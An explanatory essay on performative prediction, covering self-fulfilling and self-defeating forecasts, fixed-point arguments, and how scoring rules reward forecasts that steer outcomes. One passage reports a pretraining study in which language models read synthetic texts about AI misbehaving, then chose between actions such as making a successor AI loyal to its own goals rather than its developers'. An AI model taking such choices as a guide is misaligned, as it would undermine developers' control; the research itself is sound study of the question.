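# Steering behaviour by prediction without awareness, and what steering means for systems that have no intentions

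## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. When a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the site shows the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and clog it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) open *Performative Prediction*, their survey of machine-learning research on such effects, with both cases. A forecasting system may also push people the same way repeatedly, although nothing in the system intends or registers the push. A harder question is whether to call this mere influence, or to say that the system steers people or even has a purpose. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how such pushes arise, but biologists and philosophers have said more about what to call them, mostly in work on hearts,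 torpedoes and people.

An invented case keeps the question in view. A town holds a fair, and a program publishes a probability p that the fair will sell out. People read the number. Some buy early for fear of missing out, and others decide that a half-empty fair is not worth the trip. The chance of a sell-out ends up at 0.2 + 0.6p. If the program publishes 0.1, the chance is 0.26; if it publishes 0.9, the chance is 0.74. No forecast can take the chance below 0.2 or above 0.8. (The rule leaves open what would happen if the program published nothing. The figure of 0.2 is the chance after a published forecast of zero, and readers may well find that more discouraging than silence.)

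The system that forecasts attendance at the fair doesn't want a full fair or know that anyone reads its forecasts. It only turns data into a number.

### Three questions that run together

A prediction influences an outcome if it makes a difference to what happens. The fair forecaster's prediction does, because publishing 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises the chance of a sell-out by 0.48. Influence in this sense requires neither a mind nor human involvement, as the moon's influence on the tides shows.

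The question of steering, or of purpose, is whether the difference is directed at something. Wind blows leaves into the corner of a yard day after day, and a dog drives sheep into the corner of a field, but most people would say that only the dog is steering. When the forecaster's high numbers fill the fair, it is not obvious whether the forecaster is more like the wind or the dog.

By assumption, the program neither knows of the difference nor intends it, but people around it may. The running example in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) is a school district that consults predictions of who will graduate because it intends to raise the number who do. The predictor need not have any intention. Likewise, the fair's organisers might be delighted by a high forecast and pay to display it on every lamp post, but that would be evidence of their intentions, not the program's.

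Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry has a stock example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar, without meaning to warn anyone. A supporter who wills her team to score while watching on television is aiming at a result she has no influence over. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a bacterium that swims up a food gradient and finds its way back after the water knocks it off course. The bacterium seems directed at food, though hardly anyone would say that it intends to eat.

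It is a mistake to use an answer to one question as an answer to another. Someone may conclude that the forecaster can't be steering anyone because nothing in it intends a full fair, or that the program "wants" sell-outs because they follow high forecasts year after year. Each inference needs a further premise about what steering requires, and the rival accounts disagree about that premise.

### Prediction, intention and purpose

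Here, a prediction is an output that describes what will happen, or that people use as a description of it. The word does not imply that whatever produces the output has beliefs or understanding. Speaks (2004) notes in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that "prediction" can mean either a claim about the future or an unspoken belief about it. This section uses only the first sense, so a program that prints probabilities makes predictions whether or not it has anything like a belief about the future.

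The form of a sentence does not show whether it is a prediction or the announcement of a plan. Speaks takes up an example from the book that his guide explains: "I am going to fail this exam." Ask the student why. If the reply is that she has failed every other exam in the course, she was estimating. If the reply is that she wants to annoy her parents, she was telling you what she intends. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, drew the line there, at the kind of justification a speaker would give. (She also stretched the word "prediction" to take in orders and expressions of intention along with estimates of the future. The fair forecaster's number is an estimate and nothing more.)

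An intention is the state of an agent who is set on doing something and acts, or would act, for reasons. A person may intend to finish a job by the end of the month, type with the intention of writing an introduction, or simply type intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from these three cases, and the main problem it addresses is what unites them. Many philosophers explain all three by a mental state that causes the action, a view known as the standard theory of action, while Anscombe started from the question "Why?".

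That question has several senses, which Speaks separates. Suppose the fair forecaster publishes 0.7 and somebody asks why. One answer cites evidence, such as ticket sales being ahead of last year's. Another cites causes, such as how the program weighted and combined its inputs. A third would give the program's own reason for publishing, such as "because it needed the fair to be full". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* says that when a "Why?" of this third sort applies to what someone says she will do, her sentence expresses an intention and is more than a prediction. This sort of "Why?" does not apply to the forecaster, because the program has no reason of its own for publishing.

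Purpose is a wider notion than intention. A thing's purpose is the end it serves, and a heart or a bottle opener can have one without having any intentions. Teleology is explanation by such ends, as in "animals have hearts because hearts pump blood", or the study of such explanations. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a purpose must come from a mind. Plato credited the order of living things to a divine craftsman, while Aristotle located the end of a creature's development in the creature itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), which sets out this history, also reports the modern grounds for suspicion. Explaining a thing by a future end can seem to let the future cause the past, or to credit nature with a mind it does not have. A naturalistic account of purpose has to show that it does neither.

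### Knowing the outcome, knowing one's influence, and feeling something

"Awareness" can mean at least three things here. The first is awareness of an outcome, which means representing what is going to happen, as a traveller does when she reads the departures board and concludes that her train will be late. The second is awareness of one's own influence, which means representing the fact that what one says affects how things turn out. A teacher has this when she tells a nervous pupil "you'll pass", knowing that the words will steady him. The third is conscious experience, such as feeling the pain of a toothache, which a man would feel even if he were forecasting nothing and affecting nobody.

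People often pursue an outcome consciously without accurately predicting their own influence on it. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, a review of experiments in which participants approached more than 14,000 strangers with requests, found that the participants underestimated how likely others were to agree, by 48% on average. They missed part of the effect of asking because they didn't see how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

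The fair forecaster might be aware of the outcome in a minimal sense, since its number stands for the chance of a sell-out. It is disputed whether a number inside a program represents anything, and the *Agency* entry counts the nature of mental representation among the most controversial questions in the philosophy of mind. The forecaster plainly lacks awareness of its influence, because nothing in it stands for its readers or for what they do with its forecasts. Nothing in the set-up suggests that it has conscious experience. Steering without awareness, if there is such a thing, is primarily steering by something that does not represent its own influence. Such a system could still represent the outcome very well, as an accurate forecaster with no model of its readers would.

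### A working definition of steering

Researchers already use the word "steering" in different senses when they write about systems that predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a predictor whose outputs affect people can reduce its errors either by learning existing patterns or by shifting people towards patterns that are easier to predict. They call the second steering. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* contrasts forecasting how individuals will do with steering them to do better. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, discuss recommendation engines, games and fitness trackers whose reward depends on what the user does, so the software earns more reward by steering the user towards actions that score well. The first use judges steering by the predictor's error, the second by the good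 of the person, and the third by the reward that the designers wrote into the software.

In all these uses, steering is roughly influence towards a particular outcome that is not accidental. The phrase "towards a particular outcome" rules out cases like a thunderclap over the fairground, which influences everyone there but sends them running in every direction.

The harder part is "no accident", a phrase from the study of manipulation. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, the philosopher Michael Klenk proposes setting merely accidental influence aside. We normally judge whether someone's influence was accidental by what the person meant to do. Klenk argues that this is too narrow, because a social or technical function can also explain why influence is no accident. YouTube's recommender system is built to maximise engagement,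 so its pull on viewers is no accident. He allows that saying the system "wants" them to stay is a metaphor, but one with an explanation behind it.

Klenk's proposal allows for steering without intention but leaves others to say how much counts. An effect can be regular and still be accidental. Noses regularly hold up glasses, but biologists count that as a lucky use of the nose, not its function. There are five main proposals for what separates a push that is no accident from one that merely keeps happening.

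On a comparative account, a system steers when the outcome is closer to some particular result than it would have been under a suitable alternative, such as a different forecast or none. On a feedback account, the system must adjust its output when the outcome strays from a target. Norbert Wiener and colleagues gave the classic statement of this view in 1943, covering both machines and animals. On a selection account, a system's output has a purpose when it is there because of what outputs of its kind have brought about. The philosopher Larry Wright put this idea into a general formula in the 1970s. On an interpretive account, in the spirit of Daniel Dennett, a system steers if treating it as aimed at the outcome is a good way of predicting what it will do. On an intentional account, there is no steering unless an agent intends the outcome.

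The fair forecaster does not count as steering under the intentional standard. Whether it does under the other standards depends on details the set-up leaves out, such as which alternative we compare it with and how the program came to publish the numbers it does.

### Why this is more than a quarrel about a word

Some of the dispute may be only about vocabulary. Two people could agree about everything the forecaster has done, does and would do, and still disagree about whether to call it "steering". But they would first have to settle many questions about the forecaster's behaviour that definitions can't answer.

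Compare the forecaster with a barometer. The needle drops and a storm follows, so people use the needle as a prediction. The needle does nothing to the storm, because low atmospheric pressure produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry describes the test: set the dial with a randomising device, without regard to the pressure, and its correlation with storms disappears. Now do the same to the fair forecaster. Replace its number with a coin toss between 0.1 and 0.9, over many fairs, and about 26% will sell out after the low number and about 74% after the high one. In the old records the two instruments could look equally good, with low readings before storms in the one and high forecasts before sell-outs in the other. The experiment tells them apart. (A barometer does influence whether a farmer brings in the hay. Influence is always influence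 on something, and the barometer has none on the weather.)

A falling rock, conversely, can change what people do without predicting anything, so it has no accuracy to measure. If it blocks a road, drivers reliably take the valley route for the rest of the day. But the rock does nothing to keep them there. If a road crew clears it away, the traffic returns and nothing diverts it again.

That last point is open for the fair forecaster. Suppose it has been publishing 0.4, which gives a sell-out chance of 0.44. The local paper then moves the forecast to an inside page, halving its effect on readers, so the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.3p. If the program keeps publishing 0.4, the chance falls to 0.32. If its forecast rose to 0.8, the chance would return to 0.44. These are different programs, whether or not we use the word "steering", and a fire officer who hopes to reduce the crowd by moving the forecast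 to an inside page needs to know which one the town has.

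## How can a prediction change what it predicts?

The fair forecaster's rule, 0.2 + 0.6p, assumes that a published number can change the chance it describes. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have argued about such predictions since the 1940s, usually with banks, crops and elections as examples. They agree that this effect happens but disagree about how to define it, especially whether anybody has to believe the prediction.

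### A bank run and a wheat forecast

The sociologist Robert Merton named this phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that brings about new behaviour, which then makes the account true. He asks the reader to imagine the Last National Bank in 1932, a sound bank with plenty of cash. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed.

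He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Roger Buck (1963). An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

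In both stories, the prediction changes the outcome because people believe it, but their incentives differ. A depositor who expects a run does best to withdraw before everyone else, which adds to the run, whereas a grower who expects a wheat glut does best to plant another crop, which reduces the glut. Readers of the fair forecast are more like the depositors, since a higher forecast makes a sell-out more likely.

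### Six attempts at a definition

Merton's definition fits the bank well but the fair badly, because it requires a claim that starts out false and becomes true. No single fair, full or half-empty, could show whether a forecast of 0.7 was true or false. The definition also excludes a rumour that causes a bank already in trouble to fail. If the bank had an even chance of failing anyway, the rumour did a great deal of harm without making a false account true.

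Harel lists Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. The prediction would have had a different truth-value if its publication had gone differently. Without its publication, the people involved would not have held the beliefs they acted on. They did believe the prediction and act on it, or would have if they had heard it. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed other parts of Buck's paper but, in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions as perceptive and sound. Oddly, the fourth condition means that the fair forecast stops counting as reflexive once the town is used to it and knows what it does to ticket sales, because nothing about it is then abnormal or unexpected, even though readers react exactly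 as they did before.

In 1973 George Romanos removed the requirement of belief from the definition of a reflexive prediction. He counted a prediction as reflexive if the way someone words or spreads it is a causal factor in its coming true or false. Harel thinks this definition is too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers the open journals in his field will publish next year, and he publishes the prediction in one of those journals. Without his paper, the count would have fallen one short. The prediction comes true because he published it, even though nobody reacted to what it said. Harel takes the example as a reason to put belief back into the definition, but it is still a valid case for anyone who only wants to know whether the prediction influenced the outcome.

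Kopec (2011) objects in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that Romanos leaves no room for chance. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in a presidential election, and the only ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins go his way, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Now Smith needs all ten coins. The announcement has made Jones's victory nearly certain but has not guaranteed it, so on a strict reading of Romanos it was not self-fulfilling. Kopec calls a prediction "strongly" reflexive if spreading it is enough to reverse its truth-value, and "weakly" reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event.

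Kopec always compares publishing a forecast with publishing none, a case the fair's rule does not cover. Suppose the chance of a sell-out without a forecast is 0.5. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 would then leave the chance unchanged, so the forecast would not be reflexive, even though publishing 0.9 that same morning would have raised the chance to 0.74. The response function R is therefore more informative than the label "reflexive", because it gives the chance of the outcome for every possible forecast.

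A theory can also bring behaviour closer to its prediction without the prediction coming true. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which Marwell and Ames tested an economic hypothesis that people will contribute none of their own resources to a shared good. Most groups contributed between 40% and 60% on average. Economics graduate students contributed about 20%. If their training made the difference, it brought their behaviour much closer to the prediction. But the prediction of exactly zero was still false, and its probability had hardly changed, so Kopec's measure would show almost no effect. Lowe proposes asking instead how closely the world conforms to the theory, whether or not the theory is true. He acknowledges that the example is uncertain, because some later studies suggest that studying economics makes people selfish, and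 others that selfish people choose to study it.

Harel's own definition is based on a theory's predictions over time. A theory is self-defeating for a certain group if its earlier prediction was true, the group came to believe a later one, and their reaction was enough to make the later one false. The definition of a self-fulfilling theory swaps "true" and "false". Harel prefers this to a comparison with silence because researchers can look up both predictions in the records, but can't observe what would have happened had the economist kept quiet. This advantage is limited, because if a drought struck between the two wheat forecasts, the records alone would not show whether the weather or the growers had made the second one false. The claim that the growers' reaction was enough to falsify it is causal, so supporting it requires some kind of comparison, such as the experiment of publishing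 high and low fair forecasts at random.

### Four routes from forecast to outcome

Most familiarly, the audience believes the prediction and acts on it, as in the bank and wheat examples. The belief can be indirect. A depositor who knows the bank is sound still has reason to join the queue if she thinks the other depositors believe the rumour.

A prediction can also change what it predicts when an official acts on it without telling the people it is about. Kopec mentions a school that puts a new pupil in a reading group for poor performers, which amounts to predicting that the child will read badly. If that group gets easier books and covers less ground, the child may well fall behind, even if nobody tells her what the group is for. Merton's main application of his idea is similar. White trade unionists in the United States believed that Black workers were natural strikebreakers and kept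 them out of the unions. Many of those workers, out of work after the First World War and barred from union jobs, took the jobs that employers offered during strikes. This could happen whatever they believed about themselves. As evidence that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had admitted Black members.

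A prediction can affect people who never read it if a platform uses it to choose what to display. A visitor to a video site sees the clip at the top of the page but not the score that put it there. The same could happen with the fair. Suppose the town's website lists events in order of their forecast chance of selling out, without printing the numbers, and most visitors look only at the first entry. If the program raises the fair's number from 0.6 to 0.7 and the fair moves from third place to first, its new position will lead more people to hear about it and buy tickets.

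The last route is for people to build a model into the way they work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose scheme Lowe sets out, distinguishes three senses in which economics can be "performative". In the generic sense, people in the economy use some piece of economics. In the effective sense, their use of it changes economic processes. In the "Barnesian" sense, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, their use of it makes those processes more like the economists' description of them. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I promise", which make a promise rather than report one. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, as Lowe reports, thinks the comparison is misleading. Saying "I promise" in the right setting is promising, but writing down an economic model does not create an economy that fits it. People have to use the model, which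 then affects the economy through ordinary cause and effect.

The Black-Scholes formula is the usual example of the Barnesian kind. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973 to price options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. It uses the current share price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and its early prices often differed widely from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the formula, and to buy options that looked cheap by comparison and sell those that looked expensive, which drove market prices towards the calculated ones. The fit was good by the mid-1980s but got worse after the crash of October 1987, when traders began to charge more for protection against steep falls than the formula implied. Cheaper trading and easier borrowing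 had also contributed to the earlier improvement by making the market more like the frictionless one that the formula assumes, so some of that improvement might have happened even if no trader had used the formula.

### Is there always a forecast that comes true?

Correcting a forecast to allow for readers' reactions produces a new forecast, which provokes a new reaction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that under fairly general conditions some published forecast will nevertheless be right, and Herbert Simon applied their reasoning to elections in the same year. Harel presents the argument for any quantity that has a lower and an upper limit, and for a probability it takes only a few lines.

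Let R(p) be the chance of the outcome after the forecaster publishes p, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The forecast is accurate when R(p) = p. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the forecast falls short.

- At p = 0, g(0) = R(0), which is zero or more, because no chance is negative.
- At p = 1, g(1) = R(1) − 1, which is zero or less, because no chance exceeds 1.
- If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then g is continuous too. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between.

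When g is zero, R(p) = p, so the published forecast is accurate. A value of p where this happens is a fixed point of R. For the fair forecaster, 0.2 + 0.6p = p gives 0.4p = 0.2, so the only fixed point is p = 0.5. If the program publishes 0.5 every year, half of its fairs will sell out.

The program could have this perfect record even though its own forecasts helped to produce the crowds it predicted. On any of those mornings, it could have raised the chance by 0.24 by publishing 0.9 instead.

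The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Buck took it to be about a series of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with the audience, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. Repeated corrections can fail even when an accurate forecast exists. Suppose readers are contrary, so that publishing a forecast p makes the chance of the event R(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. But if the forecaster starts at 0.9, the chance becomes 0.1; if it then publishes 0.1, the chance becomes 0.9, and the corrections alternate between these two values indefinitely.

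Most of the objections Harel collects concern continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so a function that gives the share cannot be continuous. Newspapers round their forecasts. Shoppers treat $40 as much more than $39.99, so demand drops sharply at $40. The sociologist Richard Henshel suggested that the theorem might be logically sound but apply to no real cases.

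Some of these objections are weaker than others. The ten-voter problem does not affect the fair forecaster, because it predicts a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1 even though the fair either sells out or doesn't. Rounding often makes little difference. If R were 0.15 + 0.6p, the exact forecast would be 0.375, and a newspaper that rounded it to 0.4 would produce a chance of 0.39. Jumps in R don't rule out an exact forecast if a higher forecast never lowers the chance. On a graph, R starts on or above the diagonal where forecast and chance are equal, and finishes on or below it. If R can only jump upwards, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

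A downward jump is more serious. Say that readers who see a forecast of 0.5 or more fear the crowds, so that the chance drops to 0.3, while any lower forecast leaves it at 0.7. No forecast is then accurate. An audience that is determined to prove the forecaster wrong can always create this situation. Grunberg and Modigliani compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and did not think it important in practice. Harel is less sure. His example is a ministry economist who sets the price of wheat by predicting how much growers will supply at that price. The growers might deliberately produce less and accept a loss this year, in order to discredit him and get a higher price later. (Harel concedes that such cases would be hard to verify, since the growers would hide what they were doing.)

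Harel also argues that accurate prediction is impossible when people react in inventive ways nobody could foresee, because the forecaster cannot define R. This seems to confuse whether an accurate forecast exists with whether a forecaster can identify it. There may be a fact about how readers would respond to each forecast even if no forecaster can discover it. In that case an accurate forecast exists, but the forecaster could publish it only by luck.

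### Does anyone have to believe it?

A prediction about rocks or animals can defeat itself if it can reach someone who is able to act. Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, and pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, but that is only because nobody can change the orbit, or wants to. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that, given existing technology, an asteroid will strike the Earth in a hundred days. An engineer hears of it and invents a way to prevent the collision. In a real case he gives, many scientists expected some decades ago that the snow leopard would soon die out. Governments and conservation groups responded, and by 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature no longer classed it as endangered.

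Grünbaum had also tried to give an example without people. In his 1956 example, which Harel quotes, a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target on its present course. The computer uses this prediction to send the missile new instructions, the missile turns, and the prediction fails. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the wheat forecast. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on beliefs. That difference is real, and it excludes the missile if a reflexive prediction must, by definition, involve belief. But it doesn't show that the computer's output had no influence on where the missile went. Buck later said that he and Grünbaum had been politely talking past each other.

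Language models are a less clear-cut case. Much writing about artificial intelligence (AI) predicts that it will deceive its makers or seize power, and language models learn from that writing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the models behave as predicted. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed in the material about AI used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

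The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would carry over. The percentages show how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one at odds with what its developers want.

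| What the model read about AI | Questions covered by the documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for self-fulfilling good behaviour is much better than the evidence for self-fulfilling misbehaviour. Training on texts about well-behaved AI had a large effect even on questions the texts did not cover. Training on texts about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. After further training to follow instructions and avoid harm, the model trained on texts about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, although adding such texts only late in pretraining did lead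 to a lasting increase. Removing discussion of AI had a clearer effect, but the filter removed neutral and hopeful writing as well as gloomy writing, so the result cannot be attributed to the gloomy predictions alone. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two printed options is very different from acting in the world.

It is unclear whether these models believe anything they have read. The questions test what a model predicts an "AI assistant" would do, and the model's answer is also its own choice. A philosopher who thinks such a system has beliefs could say that it believed the texts and acted on them. One who thinks it has none would have to describe the same percentages in terms of training and word prediction, but would have no reason to deny that the texts made a difference.

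A prediction can influence an outcome only through a causal route, such as belief, a school timetable, a ranked list or a guidance signal. The route does not depend on what the predictor meant. Suppose the fair program calculates 0.1, but a typesetter mistakenly prints 0.9 on the front page. The chance of a sell-out is still 0.74, even though nobody intended the 0.9 and nothing predicted it.

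## What is the difference between influencing an outcome and steering it?

The misprinted 0.9 on the front page influenced the fair as much as a calculated 0.9 would have. Steering is supposed to be more than influence. The most exact proposal for what it is comes from machine learning, where Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning people's patterns from shifting them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the underlying theory in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. In their opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning researchers had usually assumed that data come from a fixed source that no model can affect. When the data changed after a model went into use, engineers retrained it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues instead let the source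 depend on the model, so each model the bank could adopt has its own population of borrowers.

### Two ways to make a smaller error

The argument needs a measure of error, and squared error is a common choice. Count a sell-out as 1 and anything less as 0, then square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the fair sells out and 0.81 if it doesn't. Let E(p, q) be the average cost of publishing p when the chance of a sell-out is q:

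E(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

In the second version, q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the fair is. It is largest when the odds are even and zero when the outcome is certain. The other part, (q − p)², measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. If the forecast can't affect the fair, q is fixed and the forecaster can only bring p closer to q. If the forecast affects the fair, changing p can also make the fair more predictable.

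Now suppose the program switches from an old forecast, p₀, to a new one, p. Its expected error after the switch is:

E(p, R(p)) = E(p, R(p₀)) + [E(p, R(p)) − E(p, R(p₀))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who give the general version for any predictive model, call this a tautology because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. Learning means reducing the first term, which is the error the new forecast would make if the fair stayed as it was under the old one. Steering means reducing the term in brackets, which is the change in error caused by moving the fair. If that term is negative, the move improved the forecaster's score.

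Suppose the program has been publishing 0.5, which is accurate, and switches to 1. If the chance of a sell-out stayed at 0.5, half the fairs would fail to sell out and the expected error would be 0.50. But publishing 1 raises the chance to 0.8, which reduces the error by 0.30, to 0.20. A small exaggeration also lowers the error. A forecast of 0.6 would have an expected error of 0.26 if the chance stayed at 0.5, slightly worse than the present 0.25, but it raises the chance to 0.56, which brings the error down to 0.248.

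Putting q = 0.2 + 0.6p into the error formula gives 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p² for the expected error of any forecast.

| Published forecast | Chance of a sell-out | Unpredictability of the fair | Inaccuracy of the forecast | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
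| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The only accurate forecast gets the worst score. A forecaster scores best by announcing that the fair will certainly sell out or that it certainly won't, although either forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the best model". A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that result from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is judged on the data that result from its own use. The fair forecaster has one stable forecast, 0.5, and two optimal ones, 0 and 1.

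Stability is much easier to check than optimality. We can collect the results of fairs that followed a forecast of 0.5 and see whether another number would have fitted them better. These results don't show what would have happened after a forecast of 1, so they can't establish whether 0.5 is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since none of the feedback it receives contradicts it.

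The refitted forecaster ends up at the stable forecast, 0.5. It always publishes the frequency of sell-outs observed after its last forecast, and we assume it keeps each forecast for enough fairs that this frequency is close to the true chance. If it starts at 0.9, it next publishes 0.74, then 0.644, then 0.586. Each round leaves 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5, because the slope of the response function is 0.6. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles at a stable model, and quickly, if people respond weakly enough to a change of model and the measure of error is suitably curved. For squared error and a single published probability, a slope between −1 and 1 is enough.

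A more recent result requires no limit on how people respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study "no-regret" algorithms, whose long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that any such algorithm converges to a stable equilibrium, provided that the predictor may choose between models at random. The hindsight comparison uses the data that actually arrived, not the data that another model would have produced.

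As the refitted forecaster gets more accurate, its score gets worse. Its expected error rises from 0.218 to 0.238, 0.246 and 0.249, approaching 0.25, because each correction brings the fair closer to even odds. The program also lowers the chance of a sell-out from 0.74 to 0.5. But it chooses each forecast to fit the fair as it was after the previous forecast, so it only does what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It influences the fair in a consistent direction but doesn't use that influence to improve its score.

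The direction sometimes depends on the program's first forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose program forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate. With refitting, a program that started at 0.55 would drift down to 0.1, and one that started at 0.65 would drift up to 0.9. Whether the bank survives could therefore depend on the first forecast, even though refitting has no built-in tendency towards a run.

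### What happens when the best score wins

The selected forecaster tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scored best after publication. With enough fairs to tell the scores apart, it ends up publishing 0 or 1. This could take a long time, because the penalty for a forecast of 1 is 0 at most fairs and 1 at the rest, and distinguishing an average of 0.20 from 0.25 with any confidence takes roughly 250 fairs.

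Chance decides which extreme the program reaches, since both have an expected error of 0.20. Starting from 0.5, trials of 0.6 and 0.4 score equally well, and further trials in the same direction score better still. A slight asymmetry would decide the direction. If the chance of a sell-out were 0.25 + 0.6p, a forecast of 1 would have an expected error of 0.15 and a forecast of 0 would have 0.25, so the program would end up announcing certain sell-outs. For this to happen, the program only has to compare scores that already include the effect of publication, and its code need not mention readers or full fairs.

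Extreme forecasts score best here because readers respond strongly. With the forecast on an inside page, where the chance of a sell-out is 0.2 + 0.3p, the accurate forecast is about 0.29, with an expected error of 0.204. A forecast of 0.125 scores best, with an expected error of 0.194, even though the fair then sells out 24% of the time. Failure was already more likely than a sell-out, and understating the fair's chances makes it a little more likely, so the result is a little easier to predict.

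Switching to a different strictly proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, assuming the report can't affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if every other report scores worse in expectation. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any such rule, and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a mild response function for which that forecast is the only accurate one but some other forecast scores better.

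They also proved that this is the normal situation. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is both accurate and short of the extremes is zero. For squared error, a short calculation shows why. At a best-scoring forecast p between 0 and 1, a tiny change to p must leave the expected error the same. Where the response function has slope a, this requires:

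R(p) − p = a(½ − p)

The left side is the forecast's inaccuracy. It is zero only if a is zero, so that small changes in the forecast have no effect on readers, or if p happens to be exactly 0.5. (Even then, 0.5 might be the worst forecast instead of the best, as it is for the fair.)

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly readers respond can still build a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as desired. Such rules are impractical, though, because the penalty for the same mistake becomes exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. With three possible outcomes, such as a sell-out, a half-full field and a cancellation, no proper rule can achieve this. When the predictor's influence is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. In simulations with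 five outcomes and 948 randomly generated response functions, the best-scoring prediction differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. That error is sizeable, but it comes from a toy model and doesn't estimate how far off real forecasts would be.

### Is it bad not to steer?

A forecaster can always achieve something close to accuracy after publication. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved this for "calibrated" forecasts, meaning that the event happens on 70% of the occasions when the forecast is 0.7. However people respond, an efficient method can find forecasts that pass any reasonable set of tests of this kind. Where the response has a downward jump and no single number is accurate, the method chooses at random between numbers.

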